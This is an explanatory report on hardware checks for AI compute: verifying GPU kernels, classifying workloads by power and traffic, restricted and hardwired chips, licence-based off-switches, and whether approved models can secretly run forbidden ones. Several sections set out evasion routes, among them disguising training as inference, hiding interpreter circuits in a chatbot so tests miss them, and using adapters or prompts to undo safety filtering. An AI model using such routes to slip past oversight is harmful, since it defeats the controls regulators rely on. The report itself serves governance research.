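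Mai and colleagues' system can analyse most AI kernels because they step through memory in regular patterns. It needed no changes to the kernels for running two neural networks, the image classifier ResNet18 and the language model BERT. It can't analyse a kernel that reads an address from memory and then writes to that address, because the address could be anything. The system rejects such a kernel unless the developer adds a check that runs with it. The kernels for training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contained about 7,200 memory instructions and needed 44 of these checks, mostly for sorting. The system also rejects kernels that modify their own code or jump to an address they have calculated.

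The checks were fast enough to be practical. The longest check on a single kernel took about 30 milliseconds, and checking all the kernels for training GPT-2 took 162 milliseconds. BERT then ran about 2% slower than usual, and GPT-2 training showed no measurable slowdown. Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on one consumer AMD GPU, so the figures may not carry over to data-centre chips.

The most revealing result for an allowlist is that both running BERT and training GPT-2 passed. The checker establishes where a kernel writes, and a training step can stay within its own memory just as any other computation can. Replacing one model's weights with another's would not change the addresses or instructions, so the proofs would stay the same.

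The technique could still support a check on weights. Mai and colleagues divide memory into regions, including one that customers' kernels can read but not alter. An authority could place hashed weights in such a region, and the chip would then have proof that no kernel could overwrite them after the check. The launch check could also require a matrix kernel to take one of its inputs from that region. But language models also multiply pairs of matrices that they have just computed, so the authority would have to allow some launches that use no approved weights.

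Later work has mostly focused on memory errors and similar faults. *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, catches memory errors while a program is running on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. *SHARD*, by Zhao and Hua, checks source code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and for more than memory errors. A developer can state what a kernel should do, for example that each number in the output equals the matching input plus one, and the tool tries to prove it. Zhao and Hua report proofs for several programs, including a matrix multiplication.

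Proving that a kernel fits its developer's description is much easier than discovering what an arbitrary kernel does, so the authority might be able to admit new kernels without having a person review each one. The developer of a faster matrix kernel could submit it with a proof that it still multiplies matrices, and the authority would need to trust only the program that checks proofs. The proof would have to cover the compiled code, since a compiler might introduce changes. As with signed kernels, the authority still wouldn't know which model the kernels were running.

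### Recognising work by its power use and network traffic

An observer can also measure traces of a chip's activity without reading any code. Some methods use signals such as the chip's internal performance counters to compare a kernel's behaviour with a trusted recording of the same kernel. *ShadowScope* (2025) does this to detect tampering with a known kernel, whereas an authority would want to recognise whole workloads.

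Some workloads use hardware very differently. When a language model reads a prompt, the chip's arithmetic circuits are busy and it draws a lot of power. When the model writes the answer, the chip spends more time waiting for memory. Training also requires far more communication between groups of chips than answering questions does. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group of 128 H100s would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second during ordinary training. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes a second of incoming text to answer users, roughly 1.5 million times less.

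The gap between the traffic needed for training and for answering users may shrink, because researchers have developed training methods that communicate less often and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart guess that these methods together might reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second, which is still around 150 times the traffic for answering users.

A government could also disguise its work. Scher and Thiergart think it might make training look like ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of around 20%, which a state could afford. Their remedy is to collect labelled readings from the data centre itself:

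1. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector reads the code to confirm what they are.
2. The inspector records the power use, network traffic and other measurements for each workload.
3. The inspector uses these labelled readings to build a classifier.
4. The inspector gives up access to the code, and the classifier compares later readings with the recorded ones.
5. If the readings differ too much, or the operator changes its workloads, the inspector reads the code again.

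The operator has agreed to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so the classifier doesn't have to handle every possible program. An unusual reading leads to a visit and doesn't by itself settle whether the operator broke the agreement. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as "High", with less than two years of development needed. They cite earlier studies that classified chip activity from such measurements, but they don't know how stable the readings would be over time.

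Petrie and Aarne worry that an inspector might not see the code that is really running. As a precedent for this sort of deception, they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to wrongly pass official tests.

False alarms could also become a burden. If an authority tested 100,000 chips every hour and one test in a thousand gave a false alarm, it would have 100 false alarms an hour to investigate. It could reduce the number by acting only on repeated alarms, but real violations could then continue for longer before it acted.

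Even a very accurate classifier would probably have trouble telling one set of weights from another, because two models with the same architecture should have almost identical timing and traffic. Power use varies slightly with the numbers a chip processes, but nobody appears to have shown that this could reliably identify one set of weights in a working data centre. A classifier could help to show that a chip was answering questions rather than training a model, but a version of the approved model with its safeguards trained away would look much the same as the original.

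### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to recognise and restrict one kind of computation on chips it sold. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people for performing a particular repetitive calculation, and gamers struggled to find cards in shops. In February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. In May, it extended the limiter to new versions of several other cards. It also sold separate products to miners.

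Some owners were mining at full speed on the RTX 3060 by the middle of March 2021. Nvidia strengthened the limiter, but by August miners had recovered much of the lost speed on the later cards. In May 2022, NiceHash, a mining marketplace, released software that it said restored full speed on nearly all of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon removed the limiter.

Nvidia had several advantages that an authority would lack. It had to recognise only one calculation, which was public, unusual and the same on every card. It controlled the hardware, firmware and driver. Its opponents were hobbyists and small companies, not governments. Even so, its limiter stayed fully effective on most cards for only a few months.

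In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Thousands of people had a financial reason to attack the limiter, and they could share their successes openly. They also worked on their own cards at home, where no inspector could visit. A data centre under a treaty might have cameras, seals and fewer people willing to attempt an attack.

The limiter slowed only the calculation it recognised, so miners just had to keep the card from recognising their work. A classifier that enforced an allowlist would slow everything it didn't recognise, so the holder would have to imitate an approved workload closely enough to pass. It would also slow every harmless program whose behaviour nobody had recorded, which on a gaming card would have included each new game.

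## Using an approved model to run other computations

Even if the sealed image works perfectly and the holder can change only the input, that doesn't determine what the chip can compute, because a fixed program can be an interpreter, which runs other programs it receives as input. A Python interpreter has the same hash whether its script plays chess or forecasts the weather.

Theorists have shown that a language model can also act as an interpreter, so the practical question is how quickly and reliably it would run programs.

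### Moving one model's weights into another model's input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, a step called the embedding. The length of the list is the model's width. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each with several heads. Each head calculates how much every token should draw on every other token and mixes their lists accordingly.

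Someone who could choose the embedding freely could hide another model in it. Suppose the approved model has a fixed matrix R with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The holder wants the output of a different matrix W, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which turns x = (1, 1) into (3, 7). The holder chooses an embedding E with rows (0.5, 1) and (3, 4). E turns x into (1.5, 7), and R turns that into (3, 7). If R has an inverse, E = R⁻¹W works for any W. A square matrix of random numbers has an inverse with probability 1, so nobody has to design R for this.

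Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove a similar result for whole transformers. They call a transformer universal if its internal weights can stay fixed while a suitable embedding makes it reproduce any transformer in a given class. The class contains every transformer with the same number of heads H and layers L, a given head size d and a given input size d_in, which is how many numbers describe each token before the embedding. The universal transformer has to be wider than the ones it reproduces. With more than one head, it is enough for its width to be

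2H(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) × d + H^L × d_in.

The formula comes from counting the routes information can take through the model. Information can pass through any head in each layer, so a model with two heads and two layers has four routes. Each head compares two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, to decide how much one token draws on another. The embedding reserves a block of numbers for every query and key on every route, and another block for the result at the end of each route. The fixed weights only have to select the right block at each layer.

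With H = 2, L = 2 and d = d_in = 8, the first layer needs two queries and two keys, and the second needs four of each. These 12 queries and keys take up 96 numbers and the four results take up 32, so a width of 128 is enough. With H = 8, L = 4, d = 8 and d_in = 64, the formula gives a width of 74,880 + 262,144 = 337,024. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, has a width of only 16,384.

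The heads of the target model in the second example contain 65,536 weights. To reproduce that model, the universal transformer would need 32 square matrices with about 114 billion entries each, although in one of Liu and colleagues' designs nearly all the entries are zero. The matrices are this large because the target has several heads per layer. With one head per layer and the other sizes unchanged, a width of 320 would be enough.

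Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on width for any universal transformer that works by copying the target's attention patterns, which are how much each token draws on the others. If the target has L layers with H heads each, the width must be at least H^(L/2), even if the universal transformer is given those patterns and doesn't have to compute them. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a width of 768. A universal transformer of this kind for models with that many layers and heads would need a width of at least 12^6, or about 3 million.

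This lower bound covers only the attention part of a transformer, and it assumes that the universal model has the same number of heads and layers as its target. An approved model with many more layers might need much less width. Other simulation methods might not copy the attention patterns at all, and Liu and colleagues call lower bounds for such methods an important open problem.

Liu and colleagues extend the positive result to two other standard parts of a transformer, but not to layer normalization, which rescales each token's list of numbers and appears in some form in most language models. If the input is all zeros, every embedding also gives zeros, so the fixed model always produces the same output. A target model with normalization could produce many different outputs for that input, depending on its weights. The proof for random weights also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding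 errors could be large if the random numbers are unfavourable.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks, training only the embedding and output layer. A transformer with random internal weights correctly judged whether brackets were balanced 94.4% of the time, compared with 100% for a fully trained one. On a harder task, following a chain of up to four references through a string of letters, random attention-only transformers scored only 29% to 35%, where guessing would give 20%. With normalization and connections that let information skip a layer, they reached 86% to 96%. Normalization breaks the proof but evidently makes a good embedding easier to find.

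An approved model can also receive the target's weights along with the target's input. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that takes a description of another model and that model's input, and produces the other model's output. The construction covers models with a single attention layer, and the transformer's size depends on the length of the input.

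### What a prompt can carry

An ordinary language model's embedding is a table in the weight file with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so an approved hash of that file also fixes the embedding. The holder controls only which rows the model reads and in what order, unless the runtime also accepts edits to intermediate values.

A user who can choose only tokens has much less freedom than the theorem assumes. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Choosing one token conveys about 17 bits, whereas choosing the 4,096 numbers directly, at 16 bits each, would convey 65,536. Supplying a 7-billion-weight model as text would take at least 1.6 billion tokens, even with each weight compressed to 4 bits. Many current models accept about a million tokens in one prompt.

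Models that accept images give the holder more freedom to run other computations, because a photograph contains millions of numbers that anyone can set individually. In 2018, Google researchers made image classifiers do tasks their developers had not intended. They put a small picture of a handwritten digit in the middle of a larger image and filled the rest with a coloured pattern whose pixels they had adjusted through training. They read the classifier's first ten labels as the digits 0 to 9, so the name of a fish, for example, meant zero. Several classifiers identified more than 90% of the digits correctly, with no change to their weights.

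Liu and colleagues see their theorem as support for this technique, known as model reprogramming. Other researchers have used it to make a speech model classify time series, such as sensor readings. However, the Google team found that classifiers with random weights were mostly much harder to reprogram than trained ones. Reprogramming seems to depend on features the model has already learned, so it is more like reusing the model's skills than installing a new model.

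The results are also modest for the computing power used. One of the classifiers had more than 20 million weights, yet a network with fewer than 100,000 can read handwritten digits about as well. Nobody appears to have reprogrammed an approved model to match the capabilities of an unrelated large language model.

### Transformers that run programs step by step

A transformer can run another program one instruction at a time, with each output becoming the next input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives hand-constructed weights for a transformer that does this. The transformer's input contains the program's instructions, the program's memory and some scratch space.

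One design uses a nine-layer transformer to run a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which is enough to write any program. SUBLEQ subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to a specified instruction. Otherwise, it continues to the next one. To add 3 and 5, a program can subtract 3 from a cell containing 0, which leaves −3, and then subtract −3 from 5 to get 8. Each subtraction takes one full pass through the nine layers, regardless of the program's length.

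A 13-layer looped transformer trains a small neural network supplied in its input. The input contains the small network's weights and the training examples, and each round of the loop improves those weights. The transformer's own approved weights never change.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a faster version with eight layers and 22 instructions, along with a compiler for a subset of C. The same 4.7 million weights run every program that fits. Turkcan used the model to play a simple version of Snake and to solve Sudoku puzzles. The model passed all 111 of his tests, the longest of which ran for about 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4080, a gaming card. An ordinary CPU core that executes 3 billion instructions a second would complete 30 million in that time.

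*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that web browsers use. The transformer takes a program as input and writes out each step of the computation as tokens, using at most five per instruction. Tzamos, whose company Percepta built the system, reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on a CPU, which implies at least 6,000 instructions a second. That is about 500,000 times slower than the CPU core runs instructions directly.

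The interpreter's speed depends on a special method for looking back at earlier tokens. A standard transformer compares each new token with all the previous ones, so the millionth token requires a million comparisons. Tzamos restricts the attention heads so that a search through a sorted structure finds the right token in about 20 steps. A sealed image with standard kernels would not include this search, so the interpreter would slow down as its record grew.

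*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) proves that, for a related kind of transformer, the number of tokens can stay roughly proportional to the program's steps multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For a program that uses 32-bit values, this suggests a minimum overhead of a few dozen tokens per step, times an unknown constant. But the transformer's size depends on the program, so each new program would need a new weight file and a new approval.

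### Could an authority refuse an interpreter?

The weights in these designs do not come from training on ordinary data. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction has nothing in common with how real language models learn. An authority that approved each model individually could refuse a file built as an interpreter. Loom would be easy to recognise because about 99.9% of its weights are zero and the rest take only 27 different values.

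An interpreter is harder to recognize if it is part of a normal chatbot. Several projects in 2026 added one to Alibaba's open Qwen models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes one of these projects, QwenPU, which added a simulated processor to a model with 4 billion weights. The processor can run a tiny story-writing model with 260,000 weights, but each token of the story uses about 53,000 tokens of the larger model. At a hypothetical 100 tokens a second, that would take almost nine minutes.

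Chawla and Dhiman's own system avoids nearly all of this overhead by writing the small model directly into additional layers. Their story generator needs only one token of the larger model for each character. For this to work, they had to restrict the generator's arithmetic during training, and it predicts text less well than the model that runs on QwenPU, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character instead of 0.894. The combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, compared with about 1.6 gigabytes for the original Qwen model and about 6 megabytes for the story generator's own weights.

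On ordinary text, the added layers contribute exactly zero, so the chatbot behaves almost as it did before. An authority that tested only its conversation would probably miss them. Anyone who looked at the file would notice 40 extra layers, but a smaller circuit might not stand out. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes compiling exact digital circuits into existing models. In one arrangement, the circuits added less than 0.06% to the arithmetic the model performs. The paper presents the method as useful on machines that don't allow other code to run, which is the restriction a sealed image is meant to impose.

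All of these additions change the weights, so an integrity rule would exclude them unless the developer had included them in the original file. The authority would need records from the training run to catch a circuit included that way.

### Ordinary models as interpreters

Refusing to approve interpreters isn't enough, because ordinary models can act as interpreters too. The theory starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, given enough time, and computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can do the same.

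*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. This transformer is nearly as efficient as the whole class of transformers of unlimited size. The proof shows only that such a transformer exists, so it doesn't establish whether a particular model on an allowlist has this ability.

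Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, adds the matching rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, a toy system might have four rules: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, 10 gives 1 and 11 gives 0. It would turn 101 into 011, then 111, then 110.

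A much larger set of rules can imitate a universal Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues found a single prompt that made Gemini apply all 2,027 rules of such a system correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, apply them all correctly. An automated search found the prompt by repeatedly revising it based on the rules the model got wrong.

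Each step requires a separate request to the model. A program outside the model has to store the string, send the next symbols with the prompt, and add the answer to the end of the string. This program needs no accelerator, and for the 1,857 rules it could look up the answers in a small table without using the model.

Lewandowski and colleagues also tried models with random weights, which produce gibberish in response to ordinary text. They trained a pair of small networks to translate the symbols into inputs that made the random model respond correctly, without changing the model's weights. Above a certain size, random models could also carry out all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program, but doesn't create its ability to compute.

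Turing completeness doesn't help an authority decide which models to approve. Some untrained models are also Turing complete, so a rule that excluded every model capable of universal computation would probably exclude most language models. The authority would have to consider how efficiently a model can run other programs instead.

### How many steps a model gets right

A language model that follows a procedure by writing out the steps sometimes makes mistakes, and one mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. If p is 99.9%, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. To have an even chance of completing a million steps correctly, it could average no more than about seven mistakes per 10 million steps.

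*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of different lengths. The models' average accuracy differed by about 43% between 5-step and 95-step procedures. Models that gave a wrong first answer almost never corrected it later.

*Debugging code world models* (2026) studies a model that predicts how each command in a program changes the program's variables. Its accuracy collapsed on sequences of more than 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct command at each step, so that the model only had to update the variables, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Most of its failures came from writing the wrong command.

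Giving each step its own request also helps. *LEAD* (2026) found that this kind of splitting was necessary for stable performance on long tasks, but that the remaining errors clustered on a few hard steps. High average accuracy can therefore be misleading, because a program may keep returning to a step that the model often gets wrong.

These limits are rising. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that larger models complete more steps, and that models that reason longer before answering can do more in each step. Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the step counts are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of the most steps a model can complete.

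The Lag system avoids accumulating errors because only 1,857 different requests are possible, and researchers checked them all. If the model always gives the same answer to the same request, it will never make a mistake, however long the program runs. This requires the runtime to do its arithmetic identically every time, which busy servers don't always do. The method is also very slow, since even simple arithmetic takes many steps on such a primitive machine.

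### The cost of simulating a large model

The most worrying use of simulation would be to run a forbidden model inside an approved one. A forbidden model with 7 billion weights, for example, needs about 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce a token. The table gives rough times for one token, ignoring memory limits and mistakes.

| Method | Time for one token |
|---|---|
| Running the model directly on an H100 | 0.005 seconds |
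| Running it directly on a desktop computer's CPU, with weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.07 seconds |
| Tzamos's interpreter, at 6,000 instructions a second | 27 days |
| Prompting an approved model with 70 billion weights on an H100 | 227 days |
| Turkcan's Loom, at 10 milliseconds a step | 55 years |

The two direct times assume that the chip's speed depends on how fast it can read the weights from memory. The prompted model takes about 140 billion operations per token. If it needs ten tokens for each addition or multiplication, an H100 running at its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second will simulate only about 700 operations a second. Loom needs 24 steps to multiply two small numbers and one to add them, and its default version can hold only 64 numbers in its data memory.

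Even if these estimates are a thousand times too high, simulating a large model would still be impractical. Anyone with the forbidden weights can run them on an ordinary computer's CPU, which the allowlist doesn't cover, millions of times faster than any of the simulations in the table. Using an accelerator to simulate a CPU loses the parallel arithmetic that made the accelerator worth restricting.

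A large simulation would also stand out because its record would contain billions of nearly identical steps, unlike the conversations or documents that most users produce. An authority could have the sealed image limit the number of tokens per request or flag long mechanical sequences, though a limit on repeated requests would also inconvenience people who use models for long tasks.

The most efficient methods write the inner model into the weights, as Chawla and Dhiman did, and a hash would detect the change. Simulation with unmodified weights is possible but extremely slow. Future models may narrow the gap, but nothing in this research suggests a way to remove it.

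### Uses that need no simulation

The overhead estimates don't apply to small computations. An approved model could run a short program of a few hundred steps, perhaps correctly. This matters little, because a phone could run the same program in a fraction of a second, and an allowlist for accelerators wouldn't prevent that.

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, matters more. Giannou and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to add long numbers from an explanation of the method and a few examples in its prompt. They also cite research showing that a transformer can fit a simple linear model to the examples in its prompt as part of its normal computation.

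The approved model does this at its usual speed, so no slowdown discourages the holder. A prompt can also supply facts that the developer left out of the training data. If the authority had approved a model because its developer had filtered out dangerous knowledge, the holder might restore some of that knowledge by adding documents to the prompt. A prompt of a million tokens can hold several long books. The result would depend on whether the model was capable enough to use the documents, and before approval the authority could test this only with documents it thought of.

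An approved model can also write a program for an ordinary computer to run. Tzamos describes the usual arrangement, in which the model produces code, another program runs it, and the answer goes back into the model's input. The sealed image could leave out this connection, but a person could still copy the code off the screen and run it at full speed on a CPU, or on any accelerator the allowlist doesn't cover.

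The code could be as ordinary as a spreadsheet formula or as sensitive as software for training a new model, but the kernels and the graph are the same in either case. What the model can write depends on its skill, so the authority would have to assess that skill before approving the weights.

A program on the CPU can also call an approved model thousands of times, keep track of the results and choose the next request. Tzamos calls this agentic orchestration, and many AI products already work this way. *LEAD* found that splitting long tasks into separate requests makes models more reliable, so the program and model together may complete tasks that the model fails alone. An authority that tested the model only by itself could underestimate what a holder could do with it.

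## Chips that can run fewer kinds of program

A GPU can run almost anything, which is why an authority has to approve so much software for it. Some companies build accelerators that can do less, usually to make them faster or cheaper to run. The less a chip's owner can choose, the less an authority has to approve. On some designs, a hash of the weights would establish much more than it does on a GPU.

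| Accelerator | What its owner can choose | What a matching weight hash would show |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 | Kernels, graph, weights and inputs | The approved file is in memory |
| Processor with a compiled schedule, such as Groq's | The compiled program, weights and inputs | The same, unless the authority also approves the program |
| Transformer-only chip, such as Etched's Sohu | Weights, inputs and a few settings, such as the number of layers | Nearly everything about the model |
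| Hardwired chip, such as Taalas's HC1 | Inputs, small adapters and a few settings | Nothing, because no weight file loads. The factory has already fixed the weights |

### Processors with a compiled schedule

A GPU determines many details while a program runs, such as which threads to run next. The American company Groq designed a processor whose compiler fixes them in advance, down to the clock cycle of each operation. Google's TPU compiler also turns a whole compute graph into one program before the chip starts.

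This helps an authority because the hash of one program covers the operations and their order. On Groq's design, the authority can also check the timing. If the approved program always takes 2 million clock cycles, a run of 3 million cycles shows that the chip did something else.

But the program refers to weights by their location in memory, so the holder could load a different model with the same architecture, and it would take exactly as long to run. The authority would need to check the weights as well as the program. The hardware also doesn't stop the holder from compiling another model, so the restriction would still depend on a signature check that the holder can't remove.

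Groq's processors are already in use. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed of AI services, recorded 609 tokens a second from Groq on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology since December 2025. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that in March 2026 Nvidia unveiled a system built on it.

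### Chips that run only transformers

Etched, a California startup, announced in 2024 that it was building Sohu, a chip that runs transformers and nothing else. It claimed that a server with eight of the chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement, and it is unclear whether any customers have the chip.

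A transformer-only chip wouldn't by itself stop anyone from running a forbidden model, since it accepts any weights and nearly all current language models are transformers. But one could infer more about the computation from the hash of the weights. On a GPU, the same file W can produce Wx or Wᵀx, depending on the code. If the chip's circuits can compute only Wx, the output depends only on W and x. Because the chip largely fixes the computation graph, approving the weights comes close to approving the model.

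The owner would still control some settings. If the approved model had 32 layers, the owner might set the chip to stop after 20 or to run one layer twice. Most such changes would only make the answers worse, and the authority could sign the short list of settings along with the weights.

A chip maker could also use this design to close two gaps in GPUs. The first is that a GPU's matrix kernel treats weights and inputs alike, so a holder can supply an unapproved model as input. A transformer-only chip could read weights only from a part of memory that a hashing circuit controls, and accept inputs only as token numbers. The embedding table would be in the hashed file, so the holder couldn't choose new embeddings to imitate another model. If the chip also accepted images as lists of numbers, the holder would regain some of this freedom.

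The second gap is training, because a GPU can train a model without a weight file. On this chip, the weights would have to pass the check again after every training step before the circuits could use them. No company appears to have built such a check into a transformer-only chip.

### One model built into the circuit

In February 2026, the Toronto startup Taalas introduced HC1, a chip that runs one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Taalas builds both the weights and the flow of data into the transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas's chief executive told The Next Platform (2026) that a separate memory on the chip holds any adapters and the saved results from earlier tokens.

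In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, claims that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, and that the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens a second in the company's public demonstration, which supports the speed claim but not the cost and power claims. No outside benchmarks existed at the time. Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 tokens a second for the same model on hardware from Cerebras, another maker of AI chips, and Nvidia's own figure for its H200 is about 230.

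With this chip, the authority would examine the model before the chip was made, compare the design with the approved weights, and perhaps take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they matched. Once the chip was made, no software could make it run another company's model, even if the holder replaced the driver and the operating system. Remote attestation would also be simpler, because proving which chip is running would prove which base model is running.

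The authority would have to examine the version of the model in the chip. HC1 stores some of its weights in 3 bits and others in 6, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. A safety test of Meta's original file might give a different result.

Approval at the factory is useful only if the authority can oversee the factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes HC1 with a 6-nanometre process that is several years old. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips, so a government with access to its factories could probably build a forbidden model into its own chips.

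### How far an adapter can change a hardwired model

HC1's owner can still set the length of the context window (how much text the model can take into account) and add LoRA adapters. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, notes that large adapters can sit on top of the fixed weights. The limit on adapter size matters because a large enough adapter could replace the model entirely.

Suppose the matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). To turn it into Wᵀ, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), an adapter has to add 1 to the top-right number, subtract 1 from the bottom-left one, and leave the other two unchanged. An adapter made of one pair of lists, u and v, can't do this, because making both changes requires all the numbers in u and v to be non-zero, which changes the other two numbers as well. Two pairs can do it, with one pair for each change.

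Replacing one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with another can take up to 4,096 pairs of vectors, or about 34 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix contains. An adapter with only 16 pairs can adjust the model but not replace it with an unrelated one. Bajic's announcement gives no maximum size for HC1's adapters.

A small adapter may still be enough to undo a model's safety training, so the authority would want to approve adapters too. The chip would then have to check each adapter when loading it, as a GPU would. The authority could avoid this by approving only chips without adapter memory, but their owners could then never correct a fault in the model.

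HC1's speed also makes it slightly less impractical to simulate a forbidden model through an approved one. If the approved model needed ten tokens for each addition or multiplication, HC1 would take about 95 days to produce one token from a forbidden model with 7 billion weights.

### Adoption of hardwired chips

SiliconANGLE calls HC1 a test chip. Taalas offered it to developers through an online service. The company planned to follow it with a medium-sized reasoning model in the spring of 2026 and to deploy a leading model on its second generation of chips in the winter.

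AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). According to a Russian-language report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, about half of which depends on later conditions. AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when it will sell them.

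### Off-switches throughout the chip

A chip maker could instead keep the accelerator general-purpose and control how much its owner can use it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right depending on the first bit of an address.

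Each block works independently:

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
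5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

A new random number each time prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. To disable a chip, the authority only has to stop issuing licences for it. It doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which wouldn't reach a stolen chip with no internet connection.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. That would take thousands of precise physical changes to every chip, which satisfies Rohlf's test that an attack should get more expensive as the number of chips grows. A design mistake in the blocks would still affect every chip, so Petrie suggests mixing several types of block, including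 some that use no cryptography. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence together and would use different keys for different batches of chips.

The paper describes a design and reports no working chip. Petrie's first goal is to stop a secret, privately run project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case.

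These licences permit a certain amount of computation, whichever model the chip runs. They could still give an authority leverage that remote attestation lacks, because the chips in a data centre that refused to report what it was running would soon stop working.

Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or workloads only as future work. The blocks could enforce such a licence only if they could identify the approved weights, but a block that controls an adding circuit receives only two numbers and their sum. One central circuit could hash the weight file and enable or disable the blocks, but an attacker could then target that circuit and ignore the thousands of others.

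The blocks could instead share the hashing. A simple SHA-256 circuit processes about one byte per clock cycle, or 1.7 gigabytes a second at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so roughly 1,800 such circuits could hash data at that rate. They would probably fit on the chip. Each licence would then list the hash of the portion of the weights that each block should receive.

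This works only if the same weights reach the same block in the same order on every run, and if the block can distinguish them from inputs and intermediate results. On a GPU, the holder's software affects where data goes and when. Such licences would be much easier to add to a processor with a compiled schedule or a transformer-only chip, because the authority could work out in advance what each block should receive.

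### Slowing AI work without identifying the model

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that would slow a GPU's AI work on command. Its four controls restrict the GPU's on-chip memory. One shrinks the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share. Another delays requests to that cache, and a third limits how often it responds. The fourth limits access to the separate memory inside each core.

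The table shows how much performance two typical matrix multiplications lost at each control's strongest setting, which cut the resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times longer.

| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to each core's memory | 63% | 17% |

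A smaller cache slows the GPU most when it processes a prompt, because the arithmetic keeps reusing the same cached data, while a delay slows it most when it generates an answer, because it already spends much of that time waiting for memory. Slowing both stages therefore takes at least two controls. Estimates for three complete models, including DeepSeek V3 and a 70-billion-weight Llama 3, followed the same pattern.

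Ma and colleagues also tested six other programs, for scientific computing, graphics and converting data formats. These slowed down far less than the AI work, except for one physics simulation that relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Switching off some cores slowed nearly everything. But six programs are a small sample, and scientific software that multiplies large matrices would probably slow down about as much as a language model.

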